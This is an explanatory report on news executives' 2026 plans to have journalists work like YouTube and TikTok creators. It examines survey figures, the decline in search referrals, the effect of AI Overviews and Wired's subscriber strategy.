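# News executives' plans in 2026 to make journalists work more like YouTube and TikTok creators

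## What the news executives were asked and what they answered

Many people now get some of their news from creators, who build an audience under their own name, mainly on social and video platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Instagram. News publishers compete with creators for attention, and in 2026 many set out to make their own journalists work similarly, for example by talking to a phone camera in a personal tone and replying to viewers' comments.

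In a survey of people who run news organisations, 76% said they would try to get their staff to "behave more like creators" during 2026. This is the figure people usually cite for the plan, and it comes from *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026*, published on 12 January 2026 by the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford. Nic Newman, a senior research associate at the institute and a consultant to news companies, wrote the report around the survey. His phrase names no platform, but press coverage was more specific. *Publishers fear chatbots and AI search summaries mean another drop in traffic*, in the Irish Examiner, refers to journalists behaving like "YouTube and TikTok content creators".

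A news creator is a creator who mainly covers or comments on news, usually outside a news organisation. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) defines news creators as individuals or groups who publish mainly through social and video networks and have some influence on public debate. In a Reuters Institute podcast, *The true global impact of news creators* (2026), Newman added to this definition that news creators are independent of institutions and prize that independence.

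A reporter on a publisher's payroll cannot meet that condition, even if their videos are informal. This report therefore uses "journalist-creator" for a journalist who works for a news organisation and uses a creator's methods. Newman has a similar category, the "hybrid journalist creator", and gives the example of Jan Böhmermann, a German journalist and satirist who presents a weekly show with the public broadcaster ZDF and co-hosts a popular podcast. Creators and journalist-creators are not always easy to separate, since many of the best-known news creators in the United States used to be television anchors, and some people write for a newspaper while running their own podcast or newsletter.

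A third-party platform is a service the publisher does not own, such as YouTube, TikTok, Instagram or Substack. A publisher can sell subscriptions and its own advertising on the site and app it does own.

### Who answered

The institute invited senior people in the news business to take part, and 280 from 51 countries and territories answered between 18 November and 20 December 2025. They included editors-in-chief, chief executives and heads of digital or innovation. About half worked for organisations with a background in print.

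Newman calls this a strategic sample, and it is not representative. The institute chose whom to invite, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or treat 76% as the share of all publishers worldwide. The mix of organisations probably affects the results too, because television companies already employ people who talk to cameras, while newspapers may have to start from scratch. Each respondent also counts equally, regardless of the size of the newsroom.

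The Google News Initiative, through which Google funds journalism projects, supported the report. Readers should know this because Google owns YouTube, the platform on which the executives most wanted to spend more effort. There is no sign that the money affected the answers, and the report contains a good deal that is awkward for Google, including data on falling search traffic to news sites.

### The question about creators

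The 76% comes from question 20, which dealt with what publishers planned to do in response to creators. Respondents could choose several answers, and 263 of the 280 replied, so 76% is about 200 people. The Reuters Institute reports four main answers:

- 76% would try to get their own staff to behave more like creators.
- 50% would partner with creators to help distribute content.
- 31% would hire creators, for example to run social media accounts.
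- 28% were looking to set up creator studios and joint ventures, in which a publisher offers outside talent services such as production or advertising sales.

These shares add up to 185%, so respondents chose nearly two options each on average. Since 76% planned to change how their own journalists work and 50% planned to work with outside creators, at least a quarter of the sample must have planned both.

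The 76% figure measures what managers intend. It doesn't show how many journalists in each newsroom would be involved, whether they would have a choice, what time and money they would get, or what each executive meant by behaving like a creator. Maria Lorente Estrada, who runs the Latin American bureau of the news agency AFP, told Newman that her agency was learning from creators' agility and trying personality-driven formats and behind-the-scenes storytelling. Journalists can do both without a camera, in a newsletter or a podcast.

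Another survey gives some support to this finding. GXpress, in *Asian publishers looking to do more with less*, reported that 64.3% of 42 media professionals in 12 markets (27 people) thought journalists should themselves become digital content creators. This was their opinion of what journalists should do rather than a plan for the year.

*The video content gap* (Barrett, 2026) draws on a survey of 448 newsroom respondents in 86 countries by FT Strategies, the consultancy arm of the Financial Times, and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA. Only 41% had built up creator capabilities in-house, and 68% had no training programme for appearing on camera. The two surveys reached different people, so subtracting 41 from 76 would not give the share of executives who failed to follow through. But many newsrooms seem to want their journalists to work more like creators without having prepared them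 for it.

A newsroom can move reporters into video without a formal training programme, however. Liv Moloney, head of video at The Economist, said in Digiday's *Inside the newsroom push to turn print reporters into video talent* (2026) that more than 90 of the magazine's journalists had appeared in short videos over two years. The magazine had no formal training process. It worked with reporters already comfortable on camera, gave them more to do, and made 50 pilots before launching a video service for subscribers.

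### More video, and where to put it

The institute asked about formats separately from creators. Its report gives figures of 79 for video and 71 for audio but describes them in two ways. In the executive summary, +79 is the difference between the share of respondents who wanted more video and the share who wanted less. In a later chapter, 79% is the share who thought it important to invest more in video. Both can be right only if no respondent wanted less video. Either way, at least 79% wanted more video and at least 71% wanted more audio, because subtracting those who wanted less can only lower the figure.

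Most publishers probably want their reporters on video. In the survey, 79% chose more video and 76% chose more creator-like staff, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 55% must have chosen both. But these answers don't prove that publishers want reporters to make videos, because a publisher can expand video with professional presenters or encourage a reporter to write a personal newsletter instead.

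Newman reports most of the choices about platforms as net scores, meaning the percentage of executives who plan more effort minus the percentage who plan less. A net score of +74 for YouTube could mean that 80% plan more effort, 14% the same and 6% less, or that 74% plan more, 26% the same and none less. The score shows the direction of opinion and roughly how strong it is, but not how many people are on each side or how much extra effort they plan. Net scores are easy to misread. Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations wrote in *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* that "a net score of +74 amongst the respondents" planned to spend more on YouTube, as if the score were a group of people.

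These are the net scores for 2026 in the Reuters Institute report:

| Platform or channel | Net score |
|---|---|
| YouTube | +74 |
| AI services such as ChatGPT and Gemini | +61 |
| TikTok | +56 |
| Instagram | +41 |
| LinkedIn | +40 |
| Google Discover, a feed of articles on phones | +19 |
| Substack | +8 |
| Bluesky | −11 |
| Facebook | −23 |
| Google search optimisation | −25 |
| X | −52 |

Executives were turning away from services that used to send readers to their sites through links and towards services where people watch video without leaving. They also expected traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years. In the Reuters Institute's podcast about the survey, *What should we expect from journalism in 2026?*, Newman described the change as one from referral to engagement and from text to video. He attributed YouTube's lead to its large audience, its growing use on television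 sets and the money publishers can earn there. He said TikTok and Instagram score well because they are often the best way to reach younger people.

### What a reporter does differently

A reporter on a text assignment traditionally goes out, interviews people, takes notes and writes an article, while other people handle most of the presentation. Newman says in the same podcast that in the newer style of video, the reporter has to win attention within seconds and looks straight into the camera, with abrupt cuts and text over the picture.

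Farooq (2026), in *How to get your reporters started with vertical video*, shows what this means in a working day. He is a student fellow who spent the summer of 2026 at the Detroit Free Press, helping it to develop a method for reporters who have only a smartphone and no video team. Vertical video is short video that people shoot upright, for viewing on a phone. The method was still in development when he wrote, but its steps are specific:

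1. Before leaving, the reporter picks a template to suit the story. One is for a place with a problem, such as a restaurant facing a steep rent rise, another for a neighbourhood dispute and another for a personal story. The reporter then plans the opening, the ending and the one fact that viewers should remember.
2. On location, the reporter silences the phone, because a call can stop the recording, and keeps faces in the upper half of the frame. The reporter also looks for a few seconds of real movement, such as flames on a grill, to open the video and stop people from scrolling past.
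3. The interview goes ahead as usual. When the source makes a strong point, the reporter notes it, and afterwards asks the source to make it again, briefly, on camera.
4. In the edit, the picture changes every three to five seconds and each spoken fact has a matching image. If the reporter mentions higher prices, viewers see the altered menu. Large text carries the story for people who watch without sound, which Farooq puts at over half of the mobile audience.
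5. In the last ten seconds, the reporter asks viewers a question and invites them to comment.

That last step replaces an older habit of telling viewers to visit the website. Farooq's reason is that comments lead the platform to show the video to more people nearby. This may well work, but it keeps the viewer on the platform, where the newspaper can't sell its own subscriptions.

While the Detroit method covers making a video, Johanna Rüdiger's work at the German public broadcaster Deutsche Welle focuses more on the relationship with viewers afterward. In the Reuters Institute's *How this German public broadcaster is turning journalists into content creators*, she describes telling the news as she would to a friend, in conversational language and with fewer figures. If she posts a video about a new immigration law, people ask in the comments when it starts, whether they will have to pay more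 and whether they can get the visa now. She thinks a video that can't answer such questions is hardly worth posting. Followers also send her links to news stories and ask whether they are true.

Rüdiger has run a personal TikTok news account for almost six years, alongside her job. Deutsche Welle recently made her its first coordinator of digital talents and content creators. She coaches presenters on the broadcaster's own channels and supports journalists who have personal channels or want to start them. The two kinds of channel require much the same skills, but journalists who resign keep the followers of their personal accounts, while Deutsche Welle keeps the followers of its own channels, at least at first. Rüdiger acknowledges that many newsrooms are unsure whether a journalist's personal account competes with them or helps them.

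### What worried the executives, and Newman's warning

In the Reuters Institute survey, 70% of executives were concerned that creators were taking time and attention away from publishers' work, and 39% feared losing their best editorial staff to creator work, which offers more control and possibly more money. Newman notes that such departures are already a significant problem in large countries such as the United States, where the creator business is most developed.

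Only 38% of them were confident about the prospects for journalism in the year ahead, 22 percentage points fewer than four years earlier, but 53% were confident about their own business. Henriksson (2026), in *‘Confidence born of adaptation’*, reports that 63% of news executives in WAN-IFRA's survey felt positive about their prospects for the year. Newman found the most confidence among upmarket publishers with subscribers who come to them directly. For these companies at least, asking reporters to act like creators looks more like a way to protect a business that already works than a last resort.

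Newman warned against shifting too far towards personalities. He headed his discussion of the 76% with a question about the drawbacks, one of which was editorial. Many publishers had deliberately kept their journalists' personalities in the background, for the sake of objectivity or a consistent voice. Much of what popular news creators produce is opinion, often partisan, and they have no institutional duty to be fair. In a June 2026 podcast on the Reuters Institute's research into news creators, Newman said that audiences like a creator's strong point of view, but that this is also what fits worst with journalistic norms, and he called the balance difficult.

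The other risk was that a publisher might help a journalist build a following and then lose both the journalist and the audience, as had happened at the Washington Post. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of respondents planned to make their staff more like creators but did not report any worry about losing talent to the creator business.

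## How the loss of search traffic became a reason to put reporters on camera

Many people reach a news site through a link on another service, such as a search engine or a social network. Publishers call these visits referral traffic. When Google sends fewer people, publishers lose advertising income and possible subscribers, and they look for an audience elsewhere. The argument that leads from there to reporters on camera has four steps:

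1. Search engines send fewer readers to news sites than they used to.
2. AI can rewrite a text article at almost no cost, but it can't replace a person viewers know or a video they want to watch as a whole.
3. Attention has moved to video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok.
4. Reporters should therefore appear on those platforms as themselves.

The Reuters Institute did not ask its respondents whether they accepted this argument as a whole. It describes their plans for more video and audio as "a direct response to the AI threat", and Oxford's Department of Politics and International Relations lists video platforms among the ways they hope to counter the decline in search. But the institute explains the plan to make staff behave more like creators as a response to competition from creators and to a shift of trust towards personalities, so a publisher that had lost no search traffic might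 still want its reporters on camera.

On earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025, executives from five publishers described how they were protecting their companies from falling traffic, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Their strategies included video, direct relationships with readers and licensing content to AI companies.

### Search sends fewer readers

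Most of the traffic figures come from Chartbeat, whose software counts readers on thousands of news and media sites. For the Reuters Institute, it compared November 2025 with November 2024 on more than 2,500 sites. Referrals from Google search fell by 33% worldwide and by 38% in the United States. Press Gazette noted from the same data that referrals from Google Discover fell by 21%.

The executives expect search traffic to fall by 43% over three years. The institute's report also cites Chartbeat data showing that referrals from Facebook to news sites had already fallen by the same percentage. The report gives the period of the Facebook fall as three years in one place and two and a half in another. That fall had stopped by the time of the survey, and Press Gazette's figures show Facebook referrals rising by 9% in the year to November 2025.

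The forecast is an average of very different answers. A few of the 268 people who replied expected to lose less than 20% of their search traffic, while around a fifth expected to lose more than 75%.

So far the pessimists look closer to the truth. A loss of 43% over three years is about 17% a year. But Google search referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice the previous year's rate, according to Chartbeat figures in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Three years of 40% declines would remove 78% of search traffic. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that traffic from Google Discover also fell faster.

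In the third quarter of 2026, search engines supplied 12% of pageviews at North American publishers, down from 21% a year earlier, according to *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds* (Rijo, 2026). The share fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks and rose only in Africa. *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026) points out that a lower share alone doesn't show that search sent fewer pageviews, because other sources may have grown. But Chartbeat says total traffic across its network was steady. If that was also true in North America, search pageviews there fell by about two-fifths, which fits the July figure.

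Individual companies report similar losses. In November 2026 the American digital publisher Ziff Davis said its referrals from unpaid Google search results had fallen by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

Publishers can lose search traffic and still keep most of their audience, however. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI's impact is complicated* reports that average weekly pageviews across its network fell only 6%, from 7.64 billion in 2024 to 7.19 billion in 2025. Clicks from one page of a site to another rose from about 38% of pageviews to 41%. Visits with no recorded source, many of them from links that people share by email or in private messages, rose from 7% to 10%.

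*Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) gives a bleaker picture. Its chart, from the web analytics company Similarweb, shows US visits to top news sites falling 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. Chartbeat counts page views rather than visits, so its total can stay steady if fewer visitors each read more pages. Similarweb's chart also starts at a peak, in the month of a presidential election.

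Over two years, search referrals fell by 60% at small sites (those with 1,000 to 10,000 pageviews a day), 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Small sites have the strongest reason to look for readers elsewhere, but probably the least money for making video.

### How AI Overviews reduce clicks

AI Overviews, which Google introduced in 2024, are AI-written answers that appear above its search results. For each query, Google's systems first determine whether a summary would add anything to the usual results and whether they can produce a good one. If so, a version of Google's Gemini model writes an answer from web pages that the search system retrieves, and links to them. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of these answers and found a median of eight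 links per summary. A reader who is satisfied with the answer doesn't need to open any of them.

The best evidence on how AI Overviews affect clicks comes from an experiment by Agarwal and Sen. In early 2026, they recruited more than 1,000 people to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension removed AI Overviews from Google's results for some of them, chosen at random. Where an overview appeared, people clicked on 39.8% fewer unpaid links to other sites, and 34.5% more searches ended without a click. Clicks on advertisements did not change. Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or how quickly they left.

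Observational data point in the same direction. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of cases when they saw an AI summary, half the rate of people who did not see one, as Fortune (2025) reported. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked on sources cited in the summary even less often, in about 1% of visits to pages with one. Both studies followed 900 Americans, probably the same ones, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

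None of this shows how much of publishers' losses AI has caused, and Chartbeat's data can't either. If the experiment's 40% applies to news sites, AI Overviews could have caused a 33% fall in search referrals by themselves only if they appeared on about five in six of the searches that used to bring people to those sites. The Reuters Institute reported that they appeared on about 10% of US search results. The marketing software company Semrush later estimated that they appeared on 47% of all results pages, but even that rate would explain a fall of only about 19%.

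The calculation is rough, because AI Overviews may appear most often on the searches that used to produce clicks, but other causes probably matter too. November 2024 was an election month in the United States, and a year later there was less news to search for, though that explanation doesn't work for the comparison between July 2025 and July 2026. Some publishers were also losing search traffic before AI Overviews existed. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, and Google introduced the summaries only in the last year or so of that period.

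*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) also suggests a smaller effect across a whole site. Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different places, so the paper compares English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in German and French. The overviews reduced search traffic to the English articles by about 5%. This is consistent with the experiment, since many Wikipedia searches would have shown no overview.

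Some readers may use chatbots instead of search engines, and chatbots send few of them to publishers. The Reuters Institute reported that Google search sent publishers 500 times as many referrals as ChatGPT.

### Hard news is less protected than it was

In its January 2026 report, the Reuters Institute described searches for hard news as largely exempt from AI Overviews and thought sites offering weather, television listings or horoscopes were more at risk. A Google vice-president had told a news event that the overviews "are purposefully not triggered for hard news queries", as quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories*.

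News searches were never fully exempt from AI overviews. In Australia, nearly half of the political and news-related searches in an audit from April to June 2025 produced one, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026). Many of those searches were about long-running political issues rather than the day's events, which seems to make overviews more likely. In March 2026, NewzDash, a company that tracks news in search results, found overviews on only 5.4% of searches for breaking news and major headlines. Its other figures, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026), include 14.4% for national news, 16.9% for world news and 60.5% for health. Xu and colleagues, who ran trending US searches in March and April, found overviews on 7.5% of those about politics.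 The wording of a search mattered even more than its subject. Across all the subjects they searched, overviews appeared on 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of other searches.

By the summer, the protection was weakening. Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, reported on 30 July that Google was increasingly using AI Overviews to summarise breaking news and had started to put Top Stories, its row of links to news articles, inside some of the summaries. In 15.5% of the trending-news results with a Top Stories row, the row was inside the summary. Links placed there are higher on the page than links below an overview, which may win back some clicks, but NewzDash had no data on that yet. Google has also begun to let publishers withdraw from AI Overviews, starting in the United Kingdom, but those that do will probably lose their place in the new row of links.

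AI Overviews are now a bigger threat to newspapers that depend on breaking news than they were when the executives answered the survey, but still a much smaller threat than they are to health sites.

### Whether video is safer than text

The executives worry about text partly because of competition. "If creating text no longer costs anything, that brings brutal new competition", Christof Zimmer, chief product officer of the German magazine Der Spiegel, told the Reuters Institute. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, already has more than 30 reporters who use an AI tool to draft up to 30 stories a day, which they then check and add to.

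The executives planned to move away from what AI does well. Service journalism had a net score of −42 and general news −38, while on-the-ground reporting scored +91. This shift doesn't require a camera, so the case for video rests on a further claim, that a chatbot can easily summarise an article but is more likely to link to a well-made video, which people will then watch in full. Newman reported this claim but added, "at least that is the theory".

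The theory is partly right, because Google's AI does link to video. In the study by Xu and colleagues, AI Overviews cited YouTube more than any other site, with 5.5% of all citations, ahead of Wikipedia. Facebook and Instagram came third and fourth, and USA Today, the highest-placed news publisher, had 2.8%. But if people click on cited sources about 1% of the time, a link to a reporter's video in an AI Overview will seldom lead anyone to watch it. The study also doesn't show how many of the cited videos came from news organisations.

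The other part of the theory, that AI can't easily summarise a video, is already out of date. YouTube automatically captions many videos, giving language models text they can process like any article. Google's Gemini can summarise a YouTube video from its link. YouTube has added a button that lets some viewers ask an AI system about the video they are watching, and in June 2025 it began testing AI-written descriptions above some of its search results.

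How easily an AI summary can replace a video depends on what is in the video. If a reporter explains a new immigration law to the camera, nearly all the information is in the words, and a summary can convey it as easily as it could from an article. A summary of footage from a flood or a courtroom confrontation leaves out what most people wanted to see. Short explainers are an obvious place for a text reporter to start because they are cheap to make and need no camera crew, but they are also the videos AI can most easily replace.

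Video will also face cheap competition. The Reuters Institute notes that tools such as OpenAI's Sora can now generate convincing footage and animation, and it expects creators to use them.

The claim about a known person is stronger, because AI can repeat what a reporter found out but can't supply a reporter whom viewers trust or enjoy listening to. But this is a reason to make reporters better known, and that can be done without video.

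### Attention has moved to places that rarely link out

As part of its evidence that attention has moved, the Reuters Institute cites a court filing in which Meta disclosed that posts from friends and family take up only 17% of the time people spend on Facebook and 7% on Instagram. Most of the rest goes to videos and other posts from strangers, which Meta's software selects for each user. Some publishers have changed their minds and followed the audience. NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, had left TikTok to concentrate on its own website, but has restarted its TikTok news account because so many young people use the platform for news.

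This shift explains both why a publisher might want to be on TikTok and why being there brings so few people to its site. A text post can carry a link and a reason to click it, while a video feed keeps people watching the next video. The institute blames this for the fall in referrals from Facebook and a 46% fall in those from X.

Chartbeat's data suggest that a publisher that mainly wants to regain lost visits should focus on readers who already come to it, because pageviews from those readers have grown. Putting reporters on YouTube and TikTok has to benefit the publisher in another way, either through payments from the platforms or through people who later seek out the publisher.

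### How many views would replace the lost advertising

Suppose a hypothetical news site gets 10 million visits a month, 40% of them from search. If it loses 43% of its search visits, as the executives expected on average, it loses 1.72 million visits a month, or about 17% of the total. Many sites rely less on search and would lose a smaller share.

Suppose also that the site earns $20 in advertising for every 1,000 visits, for example from two pages per visit at $10 per 1,000 pageviews. It would then lose $34,400 a month in advertising revenue.

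YouTube and TikTok pay for views in different ways:

- **Ordinary YouTube videos.** A channel in YouTube's partner programme receives 55% of the net revenue from the advertisements shown with its videos.
- **YouTube Shorts.** Under terms that YouTube introduced in February 2023, it pools the advertising revenue from the Shorts feed, allocates part of it to creators according to their views, and pays them 45% of their allocation.
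- **TikTok.** The Creator Rewards Program, which TikTok launched in 2024, pays only for original videos longer than a minute and doesn't count people who leave within five seconds. TikTok sets no fixed price per view. For selected publishers it also has a scheme called Pulse Premiere, announced in 2023, which shares half of the revenue from advertisements placed next to their videos.

Payments per view vary widely by country, subject and season, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The YouTube rate for ordinary videos is based on advertisements bringing in $10 per 1,000 views before YouTube takes its share. The other two rates are in the range creators have commonly reported.

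| Type of video | Assumed payment per 1,000 views | Views needed each month to replace $34,400 | Views needed per lost visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YouTube video | $5.50 | 6.3 million | about 4 |
| TikTok video over a minute | $0.50 | 69 million | 40 |
| YouTube Short | $0.05 | 688 million | 400 |

The assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the order. Longer YouTube videos might replace part of the lost income for a publisher with a large following. Platform payments for vertical video, the format many newsrooms ask reporters to start with, almost certainly won't.

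The table also leaves out costs. An old article can keep attracting search readers for years with little further work, while a channel usually needs a steady supply of new videos. In its coverage of the previous year's Reuters Institute survey, Search Engine Journal noted that good short videos take resources to make and that earning money on platforms like TikTok is hard.

### Publishers have relied on a video platform before

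The most serious objection to the plan is that publishers would go from depending on Google's search engine to depending on TikTok and YouTube, which Google also owns. Both platforms can change their recommendations and payments without asking publishers, just as Google can change its search results. Search results also link to the publisher's own site, whereas people watch the videos on the platform.

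Many American media companies made an earlier "pivot to video" between about 2015 and 2018, cutting writing jobs and hiring people to make video, much of it for Facebook. Facebook was promoting video heavily at the time, and in 2016 it agreed to pay celebrities and media companies, including The New York Times, CNN and BuzzFeed, to produce live broadcasts.

In September 2016, Facebook admitted that it had overstated how long people watched videos. It had calculated the average viewing time by dividing the total time by the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, leaving everyone who scrolled past sooner out of the count. If 1,000 people start a video and watch for a total of 5,000 seconds, the true average is five seconds. If only 600 of them stay for at least three seconds, Facebook's method gives 8.3 seconds, which is 67% too high. Facebook told one large advertising company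 that the real error was probably between 60% and 80%. Advertisers who sued claimed the error was much larger and that Facebook had known about it for more than a year. Facebook denied wrongdoing and settled in 2019 for $40 million.

The false figures were only one reason for the layoffs, though they sometimes get all the blame. They made video look more engaging than it was, but publishers also wanted the higher prices that advertisers paid for video and the money that Facebook was offering. Depending on Facebook did more lasting damage than the false figures did. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers. Mic, a news site for young adults, had laid off writers in 2017 to concentrate on video. In November 2018, after Facebook decided not to renew a news programme that Mic made for it, Mic dismissed most of its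 remaining staff and sold itself to another publisher.

YouTube has shared advertising revenue with channels for many years, whereas Facebook's payments for live video were temporary deals. Many publishers are also now asking their existing reporters to appear in videos, rather than replacing them with a video department. A newspaper that kept its reporters could still publish their written work if YouTube changed its terms.

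Defenders of the plan also say that people who see a reporter often enough will remember where the reporter works, and that some of them will later visit the site or subscribe. They consider this more important than income from the platforms. Their view fits the revenue priorities the executives reported, with 76% focusing on subscriptions and memberships and 68% on display advertising.

In the illustration above, 3,440 new subscribers paying $10 a month would make up for the lost advertising. That is one subscriber for roughly every 1,800 of the YouTube views in the table, and the publisher doesn't have to find those subscribers again each month. On these numbers, recognition could easily be worth more than the platforms' payments. But the calculation doesn't show that videos produce subscribers at that rate. If someone watches a reporter on TikTok in March and subscribes through the newspaper's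 home page in June, the publisher has no record linking the two. View counts don't show which viewers later subscribe, so a publisher that wants to know will have to ask new subscribers how they first came across it.

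## Wired: making its best-known writers visible on social platforms

Wired, the American technology magazine owned by Condé Nast, is betting that people who get to know its reporters on social media will eventually pay to read and talk to them elsewhere. Katie Drummond, its global editorial director since August 2023, runs a worldwide editorial staff of about 120.

### What Wired set out to do

Drummond announced the part of the plan meant for subscribers in July 2025, promising five weekly newsletters, each by a Wired journalist, and livestreams at least twice a month in which journalists answer questions (Roush, 2025, *Wired is launching five newsletters, audio versions of articles*).

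A report in the trade magazine Adweek made the social media part of Wired's strategy better known that autumn. According to EMARKETER's *Journalists become influencers in Wired's new strategy*, which draws on that report, Wired had launched six video series led by its journalists within a year, including "On the Grid" and "HackLab" on YouTube. It was also making more vertical video, and its audience on Instagram and TikTok was growing.

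Wired's best-known writers are mostly specialists in subjects such as AI, Silicon Valley and politics. Arielle Goldstein, Wired's audience development manager, told a publishing conference in London that "we position our talent as the product" (Tobitt, 2026, *Wired launching forum-style app as added subscriber benefit*).

Wired's audience development leaders work in London so they can plan newsletters, social media and vertical video early each day, Drummond said in an interview for Tobitt (2026), *Wired pulls plug on UK print edition*. It is less clear whether their teams also film and edit the videos or leave that to reporters, which would greatly affect reporters' workload. Goldstein acknowledged some initial resistance to the extra work. She said it eased as journalists who took part saw people spend longer on their articles, and as others saw a chance to build a personal brand.

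### The path from a video to a subscription

Drummond and Goldstein describe a series of steps, with fewer people at each one:

1. Someone who doesn't read Wired sees one of its reporters on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. Drummond calls social media "the top of the funnel", a marketing term for the stage at which many people first notice a product.
2. A small share of those viewers visit the site or sign up for a free newsletter.
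3. Some of them subscribe. In June 2026, a new digital subscription cost $24 for the first year and $48 a year after that.
4. Subscribers get the writers' newsletters, which Goldstein calls the "crux" of the subscription. Wired wants them to sound conversational and to become a weekly habit. Subscribers can also comment on articles and put questions to panels of journalists in livestreams.
5. The most interested subscribers meet the writers, in person or in an app. In June, Wired was planning a fair in Miami for later in 2026, with tickets for subscribers only, and an app with forums where they could talk to its journalists.

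The videos and free newsletters can bring in new subscribers, while the livestreams, forums and fair mainly give existing ones a reason to stay. Some people may subscribe for the chance to talk to a writer, but if the plan works, much of the benefit should come from renewals.

Wired launched the app worldwide on iPhones and Android phones in mid-September, although Drummond had promised in April that it would arrive in the first half of the year. According to Roush (2026), in *Wired launches a new global app*, it offers a personalised daily digest of articles, and subscribers can choose their notifications and follow particular writers. His short summary of an Axios report mentions interaction with journalists but not the forums Goldstein had described, so it is unclear whether they were ready at launch.

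By early December the app was less than three months old, so even good download figures couldn't show whether it keeps people subscribed. Someone who bought an annual subscription in September wouldn't decide whether to renew until the following autumn. Drummond told Axios she was comfortable with a smaller audience if it was loyal. Wired counts readers as loyal if they return at least twice a week, and the number who do is probably a better test of the app than downloads.

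### Why promote writers on platforms that Wired wants readers to leave

Drummond wants Wired's reporters on TikTok and Instagram, although she is scathing about publishers' earlier dependence on Facebook. She says much of the traffic Facebook sent was "fake numbers", because people clicked on articles and never read them, and that no publisher can build a lasting business on platforms it doesn't own.

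The two positions are compatible if Wired uses the platforms only to introduce its journalists. People can watch a reporter on TikTok for free but have to subscribe to have a longer conversation with one. Goldstein made this argument when she asked why anyone would use Wired's forums rather than Reddit, the public discussion site. She answered that Wired's journalists don't spend time on Reddit but would be in the app.

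Creators build much of their following by replying to people on the platform. EMARKETER reports that comments on Wired's TikTok videos rose by 163%. If reporters answer those comments, viewers get for free some of what the subscription is meant to sell, but if they don't, the videos lose part of what makes creators popular. Replying on TikTok also leaves reporters less time for subscribers. A publisher could reasonably accept some of this overlap, since a one-line reply is a poor substitute for a long discussion, but it would have to decide how much of a reporter's attention to offer for free.

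Even if Wired gets this balance right, it still depends on the platforms to show its videos, and writers it has promoted may leave and take their followers with them.

Another possible limit is that Wired's Instagram audience grew far more slowly than its views. Views rose by nearly 800%, but reach, the number of different accounts that saw its posts, rose by only 33%. If both figures cover the same period, each account reached saw almost seven times as much of Wired on average as before, which may help people to recognise its writers.

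### The subscriber figures

Wired had more than 500,000 paying subscribers in June 2026. In 2025, 200,000 people signed up, and its subscription revenue in the United States grew by 24%.

These figures include print. The Alliance for Audited Media, which checks publishers' circulation, counted 482,935 Wired subscriptions in the second half of 2025, of which 280,384 were digital only. The other 200,000 or so included the printed magazine. (An Associated Press article in Newsday gives Wired 19.5 million subscribers, which can't be a count of people who pay.)

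The 200,000 sign-ups are also not Wired's net growth. Wired said the number of people subscribing directly, rather than through another company, rose by 20% in 2025. Even if all of the roughly 483,000 audited subscriptions were direct, a 20% rise would have added only about 80,000. So if nearly all the new subscribers came directly, more than 100,000 subscriptions must have ended during the year.

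Goldstein says that Wired used to sell many cheap subscriptions and that many people soon cancelled. New digital subscribers pay at least twice what they would have paid a year earlier. She says the increase did not cause many cancellations, but it applied to new subscribers, so existing ones had no immediate reason to cancel over it.

Wired says direct traffic to its site, such as visits from people who type in its address, grew by 85% worldwide in 2025 and doubled in the United States. That would be expected if people were seeking out writers they knew. But total visits were falling. Similarweb estimated 14.5 million in February 2026, 32% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest monthly figure in three years. That comparison exaggerates the fall, because Wired's political reporting drew exceptional attention in February 2025.

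### How much the writers' visibility explains

Wired's largest known jump in subscriptions came before the new offer. It gained 62,500 subscribers in the United States in the first two weeks of February 2025, while it was publishing exclusive stories about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, and the young engineers working for it. On the day one of these stories came out, people subscribed at ten times the usual rate, according to a CNN report cited by TheWrap. The low price probably helped, since a digital subscription then cost $1 a month for the first year.

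Edwards (2025), citing Adweek, reports in *WIRED's subscriptions are +31% MoM after bringing journalists to the forefront* that subscriptions grew 94% between January and September 2025, compared with the same months of 2024, although prices had doubled. EMARKETER describes the 94% as growth in new subscriptions and credits the promotion of journalists. But those nine months include the February surge, and Wired introduced the higher price with its July offer, so it charged the old price for most of the period.

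A rough calculation suggests that two weeks in February 2025 accounted for much of the increase in new subscribers. Suppose that 200,000 people joined in 2025, and that 150,000 of them had joined by the end of September. If that was 94% more than a year earlier, about 77,000 people joined in the same months of 2024, and the increase was about 73,000. An average two weeks in that period of 2024 would have brought in about 4,000 people. The two weeks in February 2025 brought in 62,500, and the extra 58,500 would be about four-fifths of the increase. If all 200,000 had joined by the end of September, the share would still be nearly three-fifths. These shares are approximate, because Wired's figures may not all count subscriptions in the same way, but February is unlikely to have been a minor factor.

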